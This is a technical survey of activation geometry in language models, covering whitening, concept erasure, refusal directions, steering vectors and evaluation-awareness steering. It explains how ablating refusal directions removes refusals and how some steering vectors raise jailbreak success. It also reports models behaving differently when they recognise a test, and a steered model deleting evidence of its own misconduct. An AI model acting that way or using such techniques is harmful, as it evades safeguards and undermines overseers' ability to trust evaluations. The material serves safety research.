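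Gaintseva and colleagues also derive an edit that swaps a concept for its opposite by subtracting twice as much as LEACE does. In the example, it moves each group's mean exactly to the other's, but only because the groups are the same size. If 90% of the data had the concept, the pooled mean would lie close to μ₊, and the swap would move μ₋ to μ₋ + 1.8r, well past μ₊. Their MidSteer method is for cases where the two concepts don't divide the whole data set between them, or where the change should go only one way.

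In preliminary trials for *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, LEACE often made control over refusal worse, even though it erases a concept while changing activations as little as possible. The paper doesn't establish why, but the geometry offers a possible reason. The aim was to make the model respond in the same way whatever the prompt. Orthogonal removal gives every activation the same component along r. LEACE gives every activation the same score along w, but lets the component along r vary. In the example, it moves (60, 2) and (40, 2) only to about (59.6, 1.8) and (40.4, 2.2), whose dot products with r are 121 and 83. If later layers use the component along r to determine refusal, they will still receive very different values for different prompts. A minimal edit suits a study of whether a model uses a concept, but it may be too small to control behaviour.

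### Task data or general text

Estimating Σ from the task's labelled examples gives the best separation on more data of the same kind. But such data often lack variation that appears in use. If every prompt is a short English question, the activations hardly vary along directions for length or language, so the inverse covariance magnifies any accidental difference between the groups along those directions. This is a good reason to follow Marks and Tegmark's advice to use the correction only within the training distribution.

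General text covers more of that variation and is available in almost unlimited amounts, but it can make a useful coordinate look noisy. Suppose the second coordinate in the example had a variance of 100 in web text because it also varies with subject matter that doesn't come up in the task. The Fisher direction would then point along (2, 1) again, and the AUROC on the task would fall back to 0.57.

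For erasure, the right covariance depends on which activations we want to leave unchanged. LEACE minimises the average change over the data used to estimate Σ, whether that is web text or 200 harmful requests. A developer who wants to preserve a chat model's usefulness would therefore do better to estimate Σ from ordinary conversations, and r from labelled examples that match the cases where erasure has to hold.

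### The vocabulary and the causal inner product

A third option uses no text. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, compute a covariance C from the model's output embeddings, the vectors that turn the final activation into a score for each token. Each token in the vocabulary counts once, so a rare word fragment has as much influence on C as "the".

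They start from pairs of tokens that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". If d is the difference between the two output embeddings, then d·h is how much the model prefers one word to the other, so d reads the concept. They want a vector to add to h that changes this preference without affecting unrelated ones, such as French over English. Their answer depends on the *causal inner product*, a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. The version they use is

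⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

The vector that writes the concept is then C⁻¹d. Adding it changes the preference along another difference b by bᵀC⁻¹d, which is zero if the two concepts are orthogonal under the inner product defined by C⁻¹. Haufe and colleagues would instead multiply d by the covariance of the activations. The two methods give the same direction for every concept only if C⁻¹ is proportional to that covariance, which is not guaranteed.

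Lee and colleagues describe the evidence for the causal inner product. Gender, English-to-French translation and the relation between a country and its capital all had linear representations, which were orthogonal when the concepts could vary independently. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same product to compare how models represent different languages. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. In thousands of dimensions, whitening alone makes most unrelated vectors nearly orthogonal. The result is therefore weak evidence for this choice of covariance unless related concepts are not orthogonal under the same product.

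Many safety concepts also lack suitable word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They keep C but apply it to differences between activations for contrasting prompts. Each difference Δ is divided by

√(ΔᵀCΔ)

before they add the results together. This quantity has a simple meaning at the last layer, where it is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the changes that Δ makes to the tokens' scores. A pair of prompts whose activations differ greatly, but in ways that hardly affect the output, thus gets more weight than it would if each difference were scaled to length one. At earlier layers the interpretation is less secure, because other layers transform Δ before it reaches the output embeddings.

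### Removing the main components of neutral text

Anthropic's study of emotions used a simpler correction. After centering the emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components that together explain 50% of their variance. They then removed those components from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σₖ (qₖ·v) qₖ

The sum runs over the removed components qₖ, each scaled to length one. The formula for the Fisher direction divides a vector's part along each principal component by that component's variance, so the weights change gradually. Anthropic's method sets the weights of the largest components to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It never divides by a small variance, so it can't magnify noise.

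If neutral text had the variances in the example, 100 and 1, the first component would explain 99% of the variance and the method would remove it. The vector (2, 1) would become (0, 1), almost the same as the Fisher direction. This would suit a probe, but a steering vector of (0, 1) would lack the larger part of the difference between the groups.

The method removes signal whenever neutral text varies along the concept of interest. Neutral conversations can differ in warmth or formality, for example, so vectors for "loving" or "calm" might lose some of their useful signal. The risk is more obvious for sycophancy, because ordinary conversations vary in how much the assistant agrees with the user. The loss seems to have been modest for Claude, since the method reduced token-to-token fluctuations without changing the qualitative findings.

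The 50% rule can remove very different numbers of directions in different models. On text like Li and Subramani's ordinary sentences, it would delete one direction in Pythia-6.9B and 240 in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of neutral text matters too. Anthropic's paper doesn't give the number of transcripts, and Hong used 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues, which probably vary less in tone than everyday chat. Comparing each vector's length before and after the removal would show how much of it was lost.

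### Too few samples

Estimating a covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating a mean. Arditi and colleagues built refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the scatter of those prompts around their group means spans at most 254 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in the other 3,842, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. Even with enough samples for an inverse to exist, the smallest estimated variances tend to be too small, and whitening magnifies the directions with those variances most.

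Suppose the example had a third coordinate with a true variance of 1 and no connection to the concept. If a small sample happened to give it a variance of 0.01 and a difference in means of 0.1, its weight in the Fisher direction would be 0.1/0.01 = 10, ten times the weight of the second coordinate, which carries most of the real information.

The usual remedy is *regularization*, which adds a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

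w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹r

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the two-coordinate example, the direction is (0.02, 1) when λ is 0, about (0.18, 1) when λ is 9 and about (1, 1) when λ is 99. As λ grows further, the direction approaches the plain difference in means, (2, 1). Regularization therefore gives a direction between those of the two methods, and researchers have to choose λ, preferably with data not used to estimate r or Σ.

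Another remedy is to discard the smallest components. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) whitened GPT-2's activations using about 2,400 vectors from text that the model generated from 40 prompts. Korun kept 256 of the 768 components and added a small constant to their variances. The 16 largest components held 98% of the original variance and the other 240 held only 1.7%, but after whitening those 240 supplied about 94% of the average squared length. This can reveal a faint signal, but it makes the results depend heavily on directions in which the original activations barely vary.

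Korun's study also produced a false positive. With 15 prompts for each of three types of hallucination, a measure computed from the whitened activations differed significantly between the types in 90% of 20 runs. With 30 prompts per type, this fell to 5%. Repeating the text generation with new random seeds hadn't exposed the problem, because all the runs used the same prompts. The false signal came from the 16 largest components rather than the small ones that whitening magnifies, so regularization wouldn't have removed it, but more varied prompts did.

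### One metric among many

Whitening rescales activations so that the reference data has the same variance in every direction. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, treats this as one choice of coordinates among many and argues against taking the result as the space's true geometry. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix A. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and A with AD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which coordinates are correct, but cosine similarities depend on the choice. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, such a change left every prediction the same but shifted cosine similarities by an average of 0.13. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean identical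 lists. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as equivalent.

Data can be whitened in more than one way, because whitened data stay white when rotated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) compared five whitening and related methods as preparation for 16 techniques that identify which pixels an image classifier relies on. Some of the methods helped substantially, but the gains varied with the technique and the classifier.

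The objection applies less to the Fisher score and LEACE than to cosine similarity. If we replace every activation h with Dh, then r becomes Dr and Σ becomes DΣDᵀ. These changes cancel in the Fisher score, rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m), so each example keeps its score. LEACE also makes the same edit, expressed in the new coordinates. The plain difference-in-means score and directional ablation depend on the coordinates. Using a covariance replaces this arbitrary dependence with a dependence on reference data, which researchers can at least choose to suit their purpose.

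Cain's argument also applies less directly to transformers than to the networks in the experiments. A transformer layer rescales its input according to the input's length. Most choices of D would change that length, and therefore the model's behavior, unless we also altered the rescaling. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve length, but they also leave cosine similarities unchanged. The original coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are therefore less arbitrary than the general argument implies, although this doesn't make cosine similarity in those coordinates a good measure of meaning.

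## Contrast sets: how the comparison examples define a direction

The difference in means between two groups contains every average difference between them, each in proportion to its size. If the deceptive answers in a data set are mostly about medicine and the honest ones mostly about sport, the difference in means will point partly from sport to medicine. A covariance shows how much each coordinate varies, but not why the two groups differ.

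Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of separate effects. The common offset cancels, so the difference in means is

r = Δconcept + Δtopic + Δstyle + Δlength + Δformat + Δnoise

Each Δ is a vector equal to the average effect in the group with the concept minus the average in the group without it. Let t be a typical activation for medicine minus a typical activation for sport. If 80% of the deceptive answers and 30% of the honest ones are about medicine, Δtopic is 0.5t. Collecting more answers shrinks only the noise term.

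Matching the groups on a property removes its term, even without exact pairs. For example, if 30% of each group is about medicine, the topic term is zero. Pairs that share a topic, a template and a length remove all three terms. But matching can't remove a difference nobody has thought of, and it can fail when effects don't simply add up, as with the random words in the test by Laurito and colleagues.

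The format term alone can be large. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) took 36 behaviours and, for each one, built vectors from the same questions in seven formats. Some formats included an answer that did or didn't show the behaviour. Others used an instruction or five worked examples to encourage or discourage it. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across formats, although no format clearly steered better than the others. If two such vectors have only the concept in common, and it makes up an equal share of each vector's squared length, then that share equals their cosine. At a cosine of 0.07, the concept would make up only 7% of each vector's squared length. The two vectors might also steer through different mechanisms, in which case they would share even less.

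### Removing a confound without labelling it

A *confound* is a property that differs between the groups along with the concept. If we know the direction of a confound, we can remove that direction from the vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) proposes *contrastive covariance steering*, which doesn't require knowing the direction but needs examples of several concepts instead of just two groups.

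The method first averages the means of all the concepts to get a shared centre, m. For each concept, it then computes a scatter matrix S, the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over that concept's examples. Because S measures distances from the shared centre, it includes both the spread within the concept and the distance of the concept's own mean from m. The next step compares the target concept with the average of the others:

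A = S_target − ρ S_others

The constant ρ sets how heavily the other concepts count. Along any direction q of length one, qᵀAq is the target's mean squared distance from the centre minus ρ times that of a typical other concept. The method keeps the k directions with the largest values, which are the leading eigenvectors of A, and projects the centered target mean onto them:

v = P(μ_target − m)

To see why this can remove a topic, suppose one coordinate is +1 for one topic and −1 for another. The other concepts are split evenly between the two topics, so the centre is close to 0. If 90% of the target's examples have the first topic, their mean is 0.8, and the topic contributes strongly to the unprojected vector. But every example of every concept is one unit from the centre along this coordinate. With ρ = 1, the coordinate's entry in A is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and the method prefers any direction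 along which the target stands out.

The result depends on the other concepts. If all the examples of those concepts had the second topic, the centre would be near −1 and their scatter near zero, so the method would treat the first topic as part of the target.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. A judge model gives each answer a score from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The researchers sorted the instructions into five topic groups by clustering their activations. They then built vectors from two equal-sized sets, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

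With the skewed set, the score of the centered target mean fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. The projected vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score with the natural mix, and its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. Deleting the topic direction from the centered mean gave a score of 0.583, but this requires knowing the topics. The projected vector therefore achieved most of the improvement that topic labels would have allowed. The planted confound was a favourable case because the topic groups came from clusters of activations, so they were bound to differ clearly in activation space. A subtle difference in tone might be harder to remove.

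In the wider experiments, contrastive covariance steering beat six other steering methods on four benchmarks in each of three models. On AxBench, asking the model to include the concept worked better (0.97 against 0.78 in Llama 3.1 8B). Contrasting the target with five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and performance declined as the number rose from 20 to 50. A larger pool is more likely to include concepts related to the target, and the method suppresses whatever they share with the target.

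### Harm, topic and refusal in one direction

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with everyday instructions, as Arditi and colleagues did. These groups differ in at least three ways. The harmful requests ask for something dangerous, they concern subjects such as weapons and fraud instead of recipes and essays, and the model is about to refuse them. The resulting vector combines all three differences, although researchers name it only after the refusal.

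Models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, which makes it possible to study harm and refusal separately. Let H be the effect of a request being harmful and R the effect of the model being about to refuse. If these effects add up and the groups match in other respects, we can predict what each comparison should give. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured the resulting directions in Gemma 2 9B:

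| Comparison | Predicted difference | Cosine with the usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful and answered harmless (usual) | H + R | 0.92 |
| Refused harmful and answered harmful | R | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless and answered harmless | R | 0.10 |

The value in the first row isn't exactly 1 because it compares directions from small samples with one from a much larger pool. The directions in the other two rows should be the same, R, but the cosine between them was only 0.28. Noise can't explain a value that low, since separate samples of refused and answered harmless requests gave directions with an average cosine of 0.77.

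Either refusing a harmful request differs internally from refusing a harmless one, or the groups differ in other ways, and both are plausible. The harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, such as "annihilate" in "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?" The harmful requests that it answers may be milder or more cleverly worded than those it refuses, so comparing these two groups removes much of H but can add a term for how serious or obvious the harm is.

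*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds its refusal vector by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, so features of harmful content largely cancel. It steers the answer when the cosine between this vector and the activations at the end of the prompt, averaged over all layers, is positive. In Llama 3.1 8B, 96% of the requests that triggered steering were harmful, and about three quarters of all harmful requests triggered it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at about 74%, but fell to 0.4% with CAST, an earlier method that steered many of these problems by mistake. The two methods also use different layers and thresholds, so the improvement may not come from the choice of contrast set.

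A threshold of zero also makes the result depend on the common offset. When Kwon and colleagues used a single layer in Qwen2.5 7B, the trigger caught every harmful request, but only 39% of the requests that set it off were harmful. Its overall accuracy was also 39%, so it fired on essentially every input. An offset pointing partly along the refusal vector would cause this, and subtracting a mean would be the natural fix.

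Kwon and colleagues built a second vector to make refusals more helpful. They told the model to refuse each harmful request in two ways, once with an explanation and a safe alternative, and once in a single short sentence. Both sets use the same requests, so harm and topic should cancel. But the instructions differ, so the vector may contain features of the instructions themselves. Instruction pairs for deception have the same problem.

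The researchers removed this second vector's overlap with the refusal vector, then steered Llama with what remained. The share of answers offering an alternative rose from 24.5% to 66.6%, but a quarter of those alternatives were unsafe. Using both vectors raised the share to 74.6%, with 18% of the alternatives unsafe.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The choice of refused requests also changes the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories of request. Ten of them use the same pool of harmless prompts, so any differences among those ten come from the refused side. The eleventh uses XSTest, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar. Some of the cosines in Gemma 2 9B were:

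| Categories | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and unqualified professional advice | 0.75 |
| Hate speech and tasks the model can't perform | 0.50 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Directions computed from repeated samples of 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts from the same category had average cosines between 0.96 and 0.99, so small samples don't explain the low values in the table. If anything, the shared harmless pool makes the directions look more alike than the refused requests are. Ten of the directions are a category's mean minus the same harmless mean, so any shift from that mean that the categories share raises all of their cosines.

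At high strength, steering along each of these 11 directions had a similar effect, making Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences between the directions. At 60% of that strength, the seven directions for unsafe content still made Gemma refuse at least 96% of harmless requests, while the four for unclear or impossible requests made it refuse 47% to 71%.

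The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limits as an AI in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals, even though the requests were harmful and clear. In Llama 3 8B, the reasons matched the directions less well.

The differences were much larger under ablation. Ablating any one of the 11 directions removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. Ablating directions built from a mixture of all the categories, using short questions that the model plainly refused, removed 79% on average. The exact prompts also mattered. In Qwen 7B, five directions, each built from a different random sample of three prompts per category, removed between 17% and 64% of refusals.

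Some geometry helps to explain why steering tolerates a poor contrast better than ablation does. Suppose the model uses a direction u* to decide whether to refuse, and our estimate u has a cosine of c with it. Adding αu moves the activation by αc along u*, so we can make up for a low cosine by increasing α. Ablating u from a component that lies along u* leaves a share of

1 − c²

along u*. This is 19% when c is 0.9 and 75% when c is 0.5, and ablation has no strength setting to increase. A vector that steers well may therefore be a poor choice for testing whether a model needs a concept.

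The categories could also differ in topic. The researchers had a language model label the subject of every refused prompt. Each category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11. The categories therefore don't match topics one to one, but the proportions of each topic can still differ between categories, which would affect a difference in means.

In a more direct second test, the researchers rewrote the prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests. Rewriting unsafe requests as ones beyond the model's abilities produced a direction that raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6, without steering, to 26. Three other rewrites had the intended effect, but changed the count by only 4 to 7 refusals, and two did not. The type of refusal clearly affects the direction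 in at least one case, but the test doesn't show how much of each direction comes from topic.

### When vectors for other behaviours change refusal

Even closely matched pairs can leave part of the refusal direction in a vector meant for something else. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examined vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the trait and one for its opposite, so the question's topic, length and format cancel. But a sycophantic answer may also express more willingness to comply, and matching the questions can't remove a difference between the answers.

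Li and colleagues added these vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on harmful requests, some with simple jailbreaks. Steering raised the rate of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. A trait's effect was hard to predict from its meaning. For example, vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

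A vector's angle to the usual refusal direction was a better predictor of jailbreak success. Vectors pointing away from that direction made jailbreaks more successful, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models. There was no clear relationship in the smallest model.

Removing this overlap from the vectors before steering reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 11% to 25%, much less than expected if the overlap caused the whole effect. One likely reason is that refusal involves several directions, as the 11 categories suggest. Li and colleagues also point out that later layers can recreate the removed component. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a vector for a compliant persona sharply reduced refusal even though it was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. Checking a new steering vector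 for overlap with the refusal direction is useful, but it can't replace testing the steered model on harmful requests.

### The limits of matching

Making the two groups too similar can produce a worse direction, even though these examples suggest matching them as closely as possible. Petrov (2026) reports in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* that, in one small model, comparing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics yielded no working refusal direction.

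Close matching can shrink the signal relative to the noise. Let n be the number of pairs, V the variance of the differences between partners, summed over all coordinates, and ‖r‖ the length of the true difference in means. For independent pairs, the cosine c between the estimated and true differences is approximately given by

c² = n‖r‖² / (n‖r‖² + V)

Suppose ‖r‖² is 1, V is 100 and we have 100 pairs. Then c is 0.71. If closer matching cuts ‖r‖² to 0.25 and V to 10, c rises to 0.85. If it cuts V only to 50, c drops to 0.58. Matching therefore makes the estimate more precise only when it reduces V by a larger factor than ‖r‖². Closer matching may still be worth doing when precision falls, because it removes confounds that extra pairs can't, but we would then need more pairs to recover the lost precision.

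Matching can also remove part of the concept. Flattering answers are usually warmer than frank ones. If we match the groups on warmth, we need examples of cold flattery and warm criticism, and a direction built from such unusual examples may miss ordinary flattery. Researchers have to decide whether warmth is a confound or part of flattery, because the activations can't determine this. They face the same choice when they write pairs of test and deployment prompts to study evaluation awareness.

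The right contrast depends on what the direction is for. A monitor for harmful requests needs the effect of harm, H, so the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests suits it, provided the harmless group includes innocent questions about weapons and fraud. A study of how a model refuses needs R, so it should compare refused with answered requests of similar seriousness.

When a property is clearly a confound, varying it equally in both groups is usually better than holding it fixed. If every example is about medicine, Δtopic is zero, but the direction includes anything specific to how the concept appears in medical text. Using the same broad mix of topics in both groups also makes Δtopic zero, and it averages over these topic-specific effects. The mix increases variance, however, which again means collecting more examples.

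### What predicts a reliable vector

A vector can be an accurate average and still describe few of the examples. In the two-coordinate example, r would be (2, 1) whether every pair differed by exactly that amount or half the pairs differed by (5, 0) and the other half by (−1, 2). In the second case, the cosines of those differences with r are 0.89 and 0, so r describes the first half fairly well and the second half not at all.

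Braun and colleagues call the average of these cosines *directional agreement* and found that it predicts how well a vector steers. They tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat by measuring how steering changed the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. Steering moved the preference the wrong way in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% for the best data set to 50% for the worst. Data sets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals, as did those in which the two groups overlapped less along the vector.

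In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to six newer models and 38 data sets. Besides agreement, they tested a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across the models, the ratio's correlation with steering success ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, and agreement's from 0.63 to 0.82. Both remained good predictors after the researchers controlled for data set or layer. Anyone building a steering vector can calculate both measures from the activations already collected, before generating any steered text.

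The cause of low agreement is less clear. Small samples can't be the main explanation in the study by Braun and colleagues. Vectors trained on 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples gave nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The study trained its steering vectors on 250 examples, and many still steered unreliably. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. Alternatively, some data sets may group several behaviours under one name. More examples wouldn't help in either case, but splitting the data set could help in the second.

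High agreement doesn't show that a vector represents the intended concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known concept direction, and their signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. But the other features in these activations were random noise rather than confounds. If every deceptive answer were about medicine and every honest one about sport, the topic difference would increase both agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio. Testing on more examples from the same data set, as both studies did, wouldn't reveal the confound, because those examples would share it.

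The size of the difference between the groups is a poor predictor by itself. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. This is compatible with the other studies, which measured separation relative to the variation among examples. Sampling noise also makes a difference in means longer. With n pairs, its expected squared length is

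‖r‖² + V/n

so a small sample tends to give a longer but less accurate vector. Bas and Novak observed this pattern: as they added examples, the difference between the groups shrank while steering improved. For a vegan persona, vectors from larger samples also tolerated stronger steering before the quality of the answers collapsed.

A large set of examples can contain little independent evidence. Bas and Novak used 200 examples per behaviour, made by combining ten prompts, five for the behaviour and five against it, with 20 questions each. Adding questions averages out the peculiarities of individual questions, but each prompt still contributes a fifth of its group's mean, along with any peculiarities it has. Writing more prompts would reduce that share.

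## Contrast pairs for evaluation awareness

A vector for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, often comes from a few prompts and sometimes from a single pair. Safety evaluators use such vectors because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. They subtract the vector from the model's activations, rerun the test and check whether misbehaviour appears. The result depends on which prompts represented "test" and which represented "real use".

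Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions can miss evaluation awareness. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after the conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned testing unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Recognising a test may not always improve a model's behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) raises the possibility that models comply more readily with harmful prompts when nothing real seems to be at stake.

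### From fewer mentions to behaviour in real use

Steering against evaluation awareness usually makes a model mention testing less. To conclude that we are now seeing how it behaves in real use, we need four more premises:

1. The vector represents recognition of a test, and not something else that differs between the prompts.
2. Subtracting it removes the recognition as well as the mention.
3. Subtracting it changes nothing else that affects behaviour.
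4. The steered model ends up in the state it would be in during real use.

### Steering in the Claude system cards

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 report on testing the model, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model works as an agent and could gain by misbehaving. Without steering, the model mentioned testing in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved.

Anthropic then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time. Four were each derived from a single pair of prompts. One pair introduced what followed as either "a fictional scenario" or "a real scenario". Another described the assistant as either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or just having a conversation. The other ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". All 14 reduced mentions of testing, but most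 left misbehaviour at 0% or raised it to between 1% and 5%. The highest rate was 8–9%, still below the rate of about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with different vectors and relied more on automated audits, in which another AI model tests Claude in scenarios lasting several turns.

| Model | Source of vectors | Random control | Misbehaviour after subtraction |
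|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 4 prompt pairs, 10 features | 10 random features | Up from 0% to at most 8–9% in the scenarios; 0% with random features |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 prompt contrasts, several features | Random features | Modest rise in audits; similar but weaker rise with random features |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 prompt contrasts | Unrelated sentence pairs | Moderate rise in audits with one vector; much less with the others and the controls |
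| Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 generated sets of prompts | Unrelated sentence pairs | Moderate rise in audits with all three vectors |

The random vectors test part of the premise that steering changes nothing else, since any strong steering might disrupt a model enough to make it misbehave. In Sonnet 4.5, random features of the same length as the chosen ones caused no misbehaviour and had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned being evaluated, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result for the features. The control is weaker for the prompt pairs, because Anthropic didn't adjust the vectors from those pairs to the same length.

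The Opus 4.5 results are harder to interpret. Anthropic attributes some of the rise in its audits to steering itself, because steering with random features had a similar effect. On tests of deception and sycophancy, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did, and some evaluation-awareness vectors made the model behave better.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its control vectors from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These control vectors resemble the real vectors more closely than random features do, because both come from subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for a similar one. Only the vector contrasting an assistant in a test with one in a conversation clearly raised misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. In separate scenarios involving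 sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector, even where mentions of testing fell substantially.

A control vector made from sentences about trains can't show whether another vector combines recognition of a test with ethical caution. Steering with a combined vector would suppress both and raise misbehaviour, and its effect would still differ from the control's. Vectors for caution or suspicion in contexts unrelated to testing would be a stricter control.

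Steering can also impair a model's reasoning without making its text incoherent. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that a compliance scan is about to uncover its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. After Anthropic subtracted the vector for testing versus conversation, it deleted the files. The unsteered model may have held back because it recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model also didn't discuss the deletion first, which Anthropic calls unusual for misbehaviour without steering. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have made the model carry out whatever actions were available, or degraded its reasoning.

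### When equal drops in mentions give different behaviour

Suppose steering vectors A and B reduce mentions of testing equally, but only A increases misbehaviour. A may have removed the model's recognition that it is being tested, while B only stopped the model from mentioning it. The model would then behave in real use as it does with A. Alternatively, B may have removed the recognition without other effects, while A also weakened the model's ethical caution. The model would then behave in real use as it does with B. Both explanations predict the same number of mentions, so counting mentions can't distinguish between them.

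Anthropic considered both kinds of explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but thought it less likely that the contrast mixed evaluation awareness with ethics, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent it. But a vector can affect harmful behaviour even if the prompts used to build it don't mention such behaviour. Vectors for other traits, for example, have changed refusal.

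*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tested nine contrasts on Kimi-K2.5, the open model with the most evaluation awareness in its survey. Four came from Claude system cards, and of these only fiction versus reality worked on Kimi. However, steering with it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new contrast, called an eval-awareness nudge, could raise or lower awareness and reduced harm at every strength tested. An evaluator who used only the nudge could conclude that Kimi behaves better when it doesn't recognise a test, while one who used fiction versus reality could reach a quite different conclusion. The paper suggests that the nudge captures the tendency to talk about testing. If so, the results of steering with it may tell us little about behaviour in real use.

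The feature for "fake or suspicious content" has a similar problem. Subtracting it in Sonnet 4.5's audits increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions. Noticing something suspicious helps a model recognise a contrived test, but it could also help the model recognise a fraudster. Subtracting the feature might therefore increase compliance in the test by removing an ability that would protect real users. Anthropic similarly says that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse, including in realistic conditions, partly by considering whether it is in a test. If so, removing that consideration would make the test less like real use.

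### Models with a known answer

To check whether steering recovers deployment behaviour, we need a model whose deployment behaviour we already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained it on documents stating that it uses type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not deployment, and that a particular cue always means a test. They then reinforced its use of type hints in tests with further training.

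They built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so it could not contain anything the model had learned about type hints. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reuse the 16 prompt pairs and describe their basic form, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Steering with this contrast made the trained model act as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present.

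This is good evidence that a vector from a simple contrast can affect the recognition that controls a behaviour. But type hints have no moral significance, so the experiment can't show whether the same vector would weaken a model's caution about harm. Hua and colleagues also trained the model to behave differently under evaluation, and we don't know how strongly evaluation affects an ordinary model's behaviour.

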